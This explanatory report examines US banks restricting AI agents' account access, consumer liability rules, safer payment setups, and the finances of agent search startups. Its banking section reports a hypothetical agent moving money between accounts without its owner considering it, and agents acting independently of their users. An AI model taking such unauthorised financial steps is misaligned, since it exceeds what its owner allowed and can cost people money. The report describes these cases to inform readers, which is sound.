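American regulators have not said publicly who bears the loss. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Wall Street executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about agents, and that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. Officials also think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises a program to pay and who is liable if something goes wrong. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the research group FinRegLab, called for clearer responsibility more than a year earlier.

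A separate rule could decide how agents connect to accounts. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data for free with services that customers authorise. Banks sued, and a court stopped the Bureau from enforcing the rule. In August 2026 the Bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the open questions include who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

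European customers have clearer rights in some of these cases. In the EU and the UK, shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The owner could therefore return the size 11 shoes whatever the shop's policy, but might have to pay for postage. The EU also requires customers to approve the exact amount and recipient of most online payments, which makes it harder for an agent to spend €180 when the customer approved €115.

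European banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day. Customers bear at most €50 of the loss in the EU and £35 in the UK, unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most customers tricked by fraudsters into sending money, up to £85,000. That rule may not apply when a fraudster tricks the customer's agent instead.

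### Security or cheap deposits?

The banks' main argument is that they can't tell an agent from its owner when it logs in with the owner's password. The agent has all of the owner's permissions, and the bank can't set separate limits for it or keep a separate record of what it did. If $900 leaves the account, the bank may not know whether the owner, the agent or a thief sent it.

An agent may also take a step that its owner never considered. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical agent that has to buy something with a card that has no credit left. The agent might log in to the bank and move money from another account to complete the purchase.

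There is less evidence of actual harm. Axios reported in October that some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. But IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, very few for such a large broker.

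Critics also suspect a commercial motive. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while agents could move idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The owner of a $10,000 balance would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The investment firm Apollo estimates that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

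That figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes the banks would have to pay interest on all of those dollars. Many customers leave money in a checking account because they are about to spend it. But even a much smaller loss would give the banks a strong reason to keep agents from moving money.

Banks are also building their own agents and assistants. Schwab has launched one called Charley, and JPMorgan is developing tools for its customers. Citi's new clause doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides, so customers take on less risk if they use the bank's agent than if they use a competitor's. But if a Wells Fargo customer lets another person use the account, the customer is responsible for what that person does with the bank's own tools.

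The investor David Sacks argues that most of the activity in the Axios report was customers sharing their logins, not a cyberattack. In a post that The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reproduces, he urges banks to support agents that act for their users. He cites American Express, whose connection to Meta's agent Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. But he calls read-only access a sensible interim step and advises caution about letting agents make changes with a customer's login.

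Both explanations are probably true. The password problem is real, but banks that want to keep deposits also have a reason to block even read-only access, because an agent with that access can tell its owner that another account pays more. Security can't justify permanently refusing agents that use separate credentials with limits. Bank of America presents its restrictions as temporary, until it has rules on who is liable. Whether banks then open a safe route for outside agents will be better evidence of their motives than their current statements.

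### Safer ways to let an agent pay

An owner can avoid most of these disputes by limiting what the agent can reach. Suppose the owner has $4,000 in a checking account, $10,000 in savings at the same bank and a credit card with a $5,000 limit:

| What the agent has | Most it could spend | Main protection if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bank login | $14,000, or more with an overdraft | Regulation E, which may not apply |
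| Debit card number | $4,000, or more with an overdraft | Regulation E and the network's rules |
| Credit card number | $5,000 | Regulation Z and the network's rules |
| Single-use credit card number with a $115 cap | $115 | The cap, plus the same card rules |
| Read-only access to the bank account | Nothing | No payment is possible |

The best arrangement for buying the shoes combines read-only access, which lets the agent check that its owner can afford them, with a single-use card, which limits the loss. JPMorgan and Citi both allow limited read-only access through approved services. Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only tools for analysing spending, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Read-only access still exposes private information, so an owner who doesn't need the balance check should give the agent only the card.

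Where a capped card isn't available, a separate account with a small balance limits losses in much the same way. The broker Robinhood keeps trading agents' money in a separate account with hard spending limits and a one-tap shutoff, XOOMAR reports. But its customers still assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", so the balance should be an amount the owner can afford to lose.

The owner should also turn on alerts for every payment and confirm each purchase before the agent pays. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, likewise wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

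If something still goes wrong, the first step depends on the mistake:

- For the size 11 shoes, start a return and ask the agent's maker to cover any postage.
- For the $180 pair, ask the shop to cancel the order before it ships. After that, return the shoes.
- For the $900 transfer, call the bank the same day, change the password and confirm the report in writing. Explain that an agent had access and what it did, because a false account could ruin a valid claim.

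The agent's program should keep a log for settling these disputes. The log should include the owner's original request, the time of every login and payment, and when the owner granted or withdrew each permission, along with the cart, messages and order number that the program already stores. It should be kept where the agent can't edit it, and it should never contain passwords or full card numbers.

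Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping these records. A card statement can take a month to arrive, the owner then has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the issuer can take up to 90 days to resolve the dispute.

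## Judging whether demand justifies the investment

Investors are betting on volume, because each errand earns the suppliers very little. Six searches and three page fetches with Exa Auto cost 4.5 cents, so Exa would need about 2.2 billion such errands a year to earn $100 million in revenue.

The investments rely on forecasts of enormous growth in agents' use of the web. Exa's chief executive, Bryk (2026), in *Exa raises $250M Series C to build the search engine for AIs*, predicted in May that agents would search the web more than people this year. He also expects that within a few years language models will run 1,000 times as many searches as Google handles today. Parallel's founder, Ora (2026), which adapts websites for agents, and Cloudflare's finance chief, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026), all expect the same multiple for use of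 the web. All four companies sell products that would be worth more if these forecasts came true.

### What Cloudflare counted

The best-known evidence dates from June 2026, when Cloudflare's public tracker showed that programs made about 57.5% of the requests for web pages on its network and people made the rest. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had expected programs to overtake people in late 2027. Cloudflare judges whether a visitor is a person or a program from its behaviour. Only about a fifth of websites use its network, according to HWSW's *Cloudflare*, an article in Hungarian.

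The count covers requests for HTML pages. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains that it leaves out video, mobile apps, games, email and the total amount of data. It also doesn't measure time spent. Someone who reads one page for ten minutes makes one request, while an agent that checks 60 shops in a minute makes 60. People still do most of the watching, scrolling and shopping online, as Thubron's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* points out.

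Cloudflare's description of the result is misleading. Weiss and colleagues wrote on its blog that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, but the 57.5% figure includes every kind of bot, even programs that check whether a site is working and criminals' password-guessing tools.

Many of these bots are much older than AI agents. Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, reported that bots made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, passing people for the first time in a decade. Cloudflare's review of 2025 found that bots unrelated to AI were already requesting more pages than people at the start of that year. The June figure is therefore weak evidence that agents caused the change.

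Two IBM specialists interpret the ratio similarly. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, Rynne Whitnah says it needs "a lot of asterisks", because scrapers and indexing programs have long outnumbered people. She calls the change a shift but "not a seismic one". She also suspects that human traffic looks smaller than it is because Google serves readers stored copies of pages. Her colleague Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. A person still asked that question, so more requests needn't mean that people want more information.

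The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer goes further, arguing that Cloudflare chose a subset of its data and that its overall traffic is still mostly human, HWSW reports. HWSW adds that Cloudflare benefits commercially from attention to bots. Ottenheimer's objection is a good reason not to apply Cloudflare's number to the whole internet, though the company's commercial interest doesn't make the number wrong.

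### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Training crawlers account for much of the AI traffic. They made 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify in June, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers made about 36%, and some of that crawling also serves agents. The remaining 12% or so came from everything else, including programs that fetch a page for a waiting person.

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, attributes 67.5% of the AI traffic it sees to training crawlers. It also reports that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, according to *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), written for the research firm PitchBook. That is about an 80-fold increase, but from a low base.

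Nobody has published the agents' share of all page requests. A rough estimate combines two of these measurements:

- AI bots made 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, on average.
- About 32.5% of HUMAN Security's AI traffic came from something other than training crawlers.
- 4.2% × 32.5% = 1.4% of page requests.

The two companies measure traffic to different websites, and the remaining 32.5% includes scrapers as well as agents. AI traffic has also grown since 2025. But even if AI bots' share of requests has grown fivefold, it would still be only about 7%.

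The agents' share of requests could be higher than Cloudflare's figure if some agents pass as people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, explains that detection systems catch programs that identify themselves or match a known pattern, but agents using a browser often look human. If a tenth of the requests Cloudflare counts as human came from agents, the agents' share would rise from 1.4% to more than 5%, while the total for bots would rise only from 57.5% to about 62%.

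Detection systems also mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov describes a University of Bamberg study in which they wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. If Cloudflare's system mislabelled 15% of human traffic, the true human share would be 42.5% / 0.85 = 50%, and bots would no longer be the majority. The study doesn't show that Cloudflare makes this many mistakes.

A bot's stated identity may be false. The consultant Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, found that the largest "AI crawler" on his site was a program searching for login details under a nonprofit's name.

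Figures can also change as journalists repeat them. Yang reports that monthly growth in the use of brokerage software provider Alpaca's API rose from single digits to about 30%, which the company attributed to agents. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* instead states that agents make 30% of Alpaca's API calls. It therefore helps to check whether a percentage is a share or a growth rate.

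### Testing the thousandfold forecast

Cloudflare's forecast is the easiest to check, because its tracker is public. In June, bots made 57.5% of page requests and humans made 42.5%, or 1.35 bot requests for each human one. For that ratio to reach 1,000 in five years, with human requests unchanged, bot requests would have to grow about 740-fold, which means multiplying by about 3.75 each year. At that rate, bots would make about 84% of page requests by summer 2027 and 95% by summer 2028. If their share is still near 60% next summer, growth will be far behind the forecast.

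Forecasts about agents need another test. The ratio of agents' page visits to people's depends on two things:

ratio = (agents' tasks / people's tasks) × (pages per agent task / pages per human task)

To illustrate the second part, Prince says a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an agent would visit 5,000. Circle's measurements suggest a much smaller gap. The research services in its test cited an average of between 10 and just over 60 pages per query, or 2 to 12 times Prince's five. At 12 times, agents would need to do about 83 times as many tasks as people to reach a ratio of 1,000. Agents running constantly in the background could do that many, but taking over people's current errands would not be enough.

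The real gap may be larger, because Circle counted only cited pages. But agents can read stored copies instead of visiting websites, so if Exa and Parallel succeed, they could reduce the traffic that Cloudflare measures. The number of searches is therefore a better guide to their sales than website traffic, which is a poor one.

Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Exa handles 2 billion requests a month, or 24 billion a year, which is about 0.5% of Google's total. Bryk's prediction about this year would require other companies' agents to run about 200 times as many searches as Exa's customers do. Some of those searches could go uncounted in public because they run through OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own search tools, so the prediction may be impossible to check.

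His longer forecast conflicts with today's prices. A thousand times Google's volume is 5 quadrillion searches a year. At Parallel's lowest list price, $1 per 1,000 searches, that volume would cost $5 trillion a year. Yang puts the world's annual spending on software at $1.4 trillion. Either the volume will be far lower than he forecasts, or the price will have to fall by much more than 90%.

### Usage, sign-ups and revenue

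| Company | Usage it reports | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Exa | 2 billion requests a month; more than 400,000 developers | Over $100 million |
| Parallel | More than 100,000 developers | Not known |
| Firecrawl | More than 1.5 million developers; 150,000 companies | Not known |
| Linq | More than 1 billion messages in total | Not known |

The number of requests is an imprecise measure of paying demand, because some requests use free credit, large customers negotiate discounts, and an agent that searches badly makes more requests for the same task. Sign-ups are even less informative, because they can include students, abandoned projects and people who registered with all four companies. Exa also changed the unit it reported, from 5,000 companies in May to more than 200,000 "teams" by November, so the increase doesn't show how many customers it gained.

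A developer count is a poor guide to revenue. If 1% of Firecrawl's 1.5 million developers paid $83 a month for the Standard plan, the company would earn about $15 million a year, and if 5% did, it would earn about $75 million. Both percentages are plausible for a company with free open-source software.

Exa is the only one of the four with a published revenue figure that an investor can use. Bryk said in October that it had passed $100 million in annualised revenue after growing almost tenfold a year for three years, according to Faisal (2026), in *Exa in Talks to Raise Series D at Around a $7 Billion Valuation*. Sacra has a similar series of estimates:

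| Date | Exa's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1.9 million |
| September 2025 | $10 million |
| End of 2025 | $14 million |
| September 2026 | $100 million |

The last figure may not be independent of Bryk's. Hu and Singh also warn, in *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, that "annualised" often means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. To get from $14 million to $100 million in nine months, Exa had to grow by about 24% a month. If it grew steadily, its actual revenue for the 12 months to September was only about $40 million.

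This is still very fast growth, and most of it has nothing to do with shopping. Coding tools use Exa to find documentation, and sales teams use it to find companies and people. Parallel's customers use it for work such as legal research, insurance claims and investment research. The two search companies could do well even if few people let agents shop for them. They are more exposed to a slowdown in the use of AI for coding and office work.

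### What 2 billion requests a month could earn

Exa's request count and list price give a rough ceiling on its revenue from ordinary search:

2 billion × 12 × $7 / 1,000 = $168 million a year

This assumes that every request is an Auto search with up to ten results, that every customer pays the list price, and that volume stays the same all year. At half the list price, the total is $84 million. The table adds two other prices and compares each total with Exa's $2.2 billion valuation from May and the $7 billion valuation it is reportedly discussing for its next round. Neither Exa nor Menlo Ventures, the reported lead investor, has confirmed those talks.

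| Average price per 1,000 requests | Yearly revenue | $2.2 billion as a multiple | $7 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 (Exa Auto) | $168 million | 13 | 42 |
| $4 (Exa Lite) | $96 million | 23 | 73 |
| $3.50 (half off Auto) | $84 million | 26 | 83 |
| $1 (Parallel's cheapest search) | $24 million | 92 | 292 |

Bryk's revenue figure falls in the middle of this range. $100 million across 24 billion requests averages $4.17 per 1,000, about 40% below the price of Auto. A mix of Lite searches, discounts and cheap page fetches would likely produce such an average, so the two claims are at least consistent.

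Exa's total revenue could exceed $168 million because some of its products cost more than Auto. In Asplund's *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*, a manager who worked on the search engine Ecosia's AI summaries says the company paid Exa about $300,000 a month. Ecosia used Exa about 500,000 times a day, so it paid about $20 per 1,000 requests, nearly three times the price of Auto. That price included having Exa write the summary. If Ecosia's usage is unchanged, it accounts for less than 1% of Exa's requests but about 3.6% of its revenue.

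Parallel has a similar opportunity. Its research tasks cost up to $2,400 per 1,000, according to Sacra's *Parallel as Embedded Agent Infrastructure*, so one task at the top price brings in the same revenue as 480 searches at $5 per 1,000. But Sacra's *Parallel* lists the company's valuation and funding among its key figures, not its revenue. At Exa's current multiple of 22 times revenue, Parallel would need about $91 million in annual revenue to support its $2 billion valuation. An investor can't tell from its 100,000 developers whether Parallel earns close to that.

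Two other AI companies offer a comparison. Modal, which rents out computing power for AI, raised money in October at a $15.75 billion valuation, with annualised revenue above $1 billion (Stanciuc, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, 2026). Fireworks, which customises and runs AI models, was valued at $17.5 billion, also with revenue above $1 billion (SVDaily, *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round*, 2026). Investors therefore valued the two companies at no more than 16 and 17.5 times revenue, respectively.

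Investors valued Exa at $2.2 billion in May. If its revenue grew steadily during 2026, it was about $42 million on an annualised basis at that point, so the valuation was about 53 times revenue. Revenue has since grown enough to bring that multiple down to 22, which makes the price look much safer than it did at the time.

A $7 billion price would push Exa's valuation back up to 70 times its annual revenue. Investors paid the same multiple in September 2025, according to Sacra's *Exa at $10M growing 11x YoY*, but growing revenue tenfold from $100 million is much harder than growing it tenfold from $10 million. To bring a $7 billion valuation down to Modal's multiple, Exa would need about $444 million in annual revenue. That would take roughly 9 billion requests a month at its current average price, or 37 billion at $1 per 1,000 requests.

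Revenue also doesn't show whether Exa is profitable. Sacra notes that Exa pays for crawling and for clusters of expensive AI chips whether or not customers use them. That helps profits if volume grows quickly and hurts them if it stalls. Outsiders can't tell whether Exa makes money on a $4 search without knowing its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

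### Could the suppliers stay independent?

*Investing in Exa* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the lead investor's case that every serious AI product needs a way to look things up, because a language model is "frozen in time" after training. This is true, but it is an argument for search in general, which OpenAI or Google could supply just as well.

The better argument is that large suppliers compete with their own customers. Ecosia already bought ordinary search results from Google and Microsoft and considered them first for its AI summaries, but found that its contracts didn't allow the product it wanted to build. A neutral supplier has no rival search engine or chatbot to protect, and its customers can change AI models without changing search suppliers.

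Independent companies can also specialise. Exa has separate indexes for people and companies, and a model trained to search code. In May, Bryk admitted that Exa had been worse than Google at code search six months earlier, but claimed that nearly every coding agent now used Exa. Speed matters too, because a voice agent can't leave a caller waiting for several seconds. Some banks and hospitals can use Exa only because it offers not to keep their queries.

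The first argument against the investment is that many developers will use the search that comes with their model because it is convenient. Google has by far the most money to spend on this kind of search. Its search and advertising revenue was $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Exa Raises $250 Million for AI-Powered Search Infrastructure* (2026). At that rate, Google takes in more than Exa's current annualised revenue every four hours. Google has also added agents to Search that monitor topics for users, and its AI Mode has more than 1 billion monthly users.

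Google's access to websites may be an even bigger advantage. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google provides about 88% of websites' referral visitors, so few sites block its crawler. They also estimate that Google can reach about twice as much information as leading AI companies can. Sites get no such benefit from admitting Exa's or Parallel's crawler. If more sites charge crawlers or block them, the independent indexes will become more expensive or less complete, while Google's may not.

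Cloudflare has power over both websites and AI companies. It sets the default rules for crawlers on its customers' websites, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also customers. Cloudflare resells Exa's search, which brings Exa business today, but it could later favour whichever supplier offers the best terms. Apple has similar power over Linq.

### What has happened so far

Growth in the use of agents explains most of Exa's sevenfold revenue increase better than Microsoft's closure of its Bing search API in August 2025 does. The closure let the independents compete for developers who had to replace Bing, and those developers probably contributed to Exa's growth. But Exa's revenue rose only from $10 million in September to $14 million in December, and the sevenfold increase came in 2026.

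Acquisitions suggest the opposite. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, bought Tavily in 2026, according to Ora's funding announcement. Elastic, which sells search software, bought Jina AI in October 2025. Neither buyer is a leading AI laboratory or Google, so the feared takeover by the model companies hasn't happened here. But both deals made a specialist part of a larger company's product range. Without the price of the Tavily deal, they give no evidence on whether Exa and Parallel are worth $2 billion each.

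The price of Parallel's cheapest search has fallen 80% since May, which supports the case that plain search is becoming a commodity. A supplier whose average price falls that far needs five times the volume to earn the same revenue. Exa added its cheaper Lite mode in October, as Sutter reported, but left Auto at $7. Lower prices may partly reflect lower costs, in which case they would reduce profits less. They may also attract new uses, such as agents that recheck a price every hour.

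The most revealing evidence comes from Ecosia, a large customer that found little difference in quality between the services it tested. Its manager told Asplund that replacing Exa would "not be super painful", and Ecosia had designed its software to make switching possible. It rejected Parallel largely because Parallel had been slow to respond and had forgotten a scheduled meeting. Good service is a sensible reason to choose a supplier, but competitors can copy it.

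Ecosia has also begun working on its own index with a French search engine. The project was at an early stage, and the manager said a company of about 100 people couldn't build an index alone. Few of Exa's customers have as much reason to try. A maker of coding tools or legal software is more likely to switch suppliers than to crawl the web itself.

The interview also gives a reason to doubt that the demand will last. The summaries brought 5% to 10% more new users back within seven days, but only 3% to 5% more within 30 days, and taken alone they lost money on each user. Ecosia paid for them out of its advertising income to avoid falling behind Google. Many companies are adding AI features for the same reason, and they could cut that spending quickly if the features don't earn back their cost.

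The events fit a market where independent suppliers survive but can't charge much for ordinary search. Their best protection is to sell finished research, specialised data or close technical support. Large companies have so far resold the independents' services or bought the suppliers more often than they have replaced them.

### The $515 million in proportion

| Company | What it sells | Money raised |
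|---|---|---|
| Exa, Parallel, Firecrawl and Linq | Search, page reading and messaging for agents | $515 million |
| Ora | Adapted websites for agents | $75 million |
| Nimble | Web data in ready-made tables | $47 million |
| Modal | Computing power for AI | $750 million |
| Instinct | A personal agent | $1 billion |
| Fireworks | Customised AI models | $1.5 billion |

Nimble's hundreds of large customers are better evidence of demand than its funding round. TechTarget's *Web data search specialist Nimble raises $47M to fuel growth* quotes Michael Ni, an analyst at Constellation Research, who takes the round as a sign that investors think Nimble has found a real market. He may be right, but using one investment as evidence that another is sound would be circular.

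Adding Ora and Nimble brings the total raised for services that help agents use the web to $637 million, less than half of what Fireworks raised in one round. That is a modest investment by the standards of AI funding in 2026.

The $515 million looks larger next to what customers spend. Yang estimates that in 2026 customers will spend $80 billion to $100 billion on the software and services agents run on, including models, hosting, search, other APIs and security, but not chips or data centres. Most of that goes to the companies that make the models. Exa's $100 million is about 0.1% of the total.

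Yang also quotes a narrower, more useful figure from the venture firm Menlo Ventures, which put 2025 spending on storage, retrieval and orchestration (the software that coordinates an agent's steps) at $1.5 billion. The four startups raised about a third of that amount, and their main business, search for agents, is only part of the category. The category has probably grown a lot since, but the investors clearly need the market to become larger than it is now.

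Yang estimates that agents could plausibly take on about $20 trillion of work a year but now handle only about 1% of it. When he scored 40 agent products from 1 to 5 for autonomy, they averaged 3.2, which means that a person still approves important steps. He finds that agents usually get stuck when information isn't in a form they can read, when they lack a login, or when they have to pay. Exa, Parallel and Firecrawl address the problem of unreadable information. Growth that depends on agents buying things by themselves will have to wait until the login and payment problems are solved.

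### What to ask before investing

An investor, or a customer about to depend on one of these companies, should ask for five figures that the funding announcements leave out:

1. **Paid requests and the average price.** If volume triples while the price falls by 80%, revenue drops by 40%.
2. **Gross margin on ordinary search.** A low price is sustainable only if it covers the cost of crawling and computing.
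3. **The share of revenue from the five largest customers.** One coding tool that changes supplier could undo months of growth.
4. **What last year's customers spend now.** This separates lasting use from trials. Because prices are falling, the company should give the change in requests as well as in dollars.
5. **Revenue from research and specialised data.** If it is growing faster than revenue from plain search, the company is less exposed to a price war.

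A customer can get some protection without these answers by keeping the supplier's details in one replaceable part of its software, as Ecosia does. This costs little, and it also helps if the supplier raises its prices, changes owner or closes.
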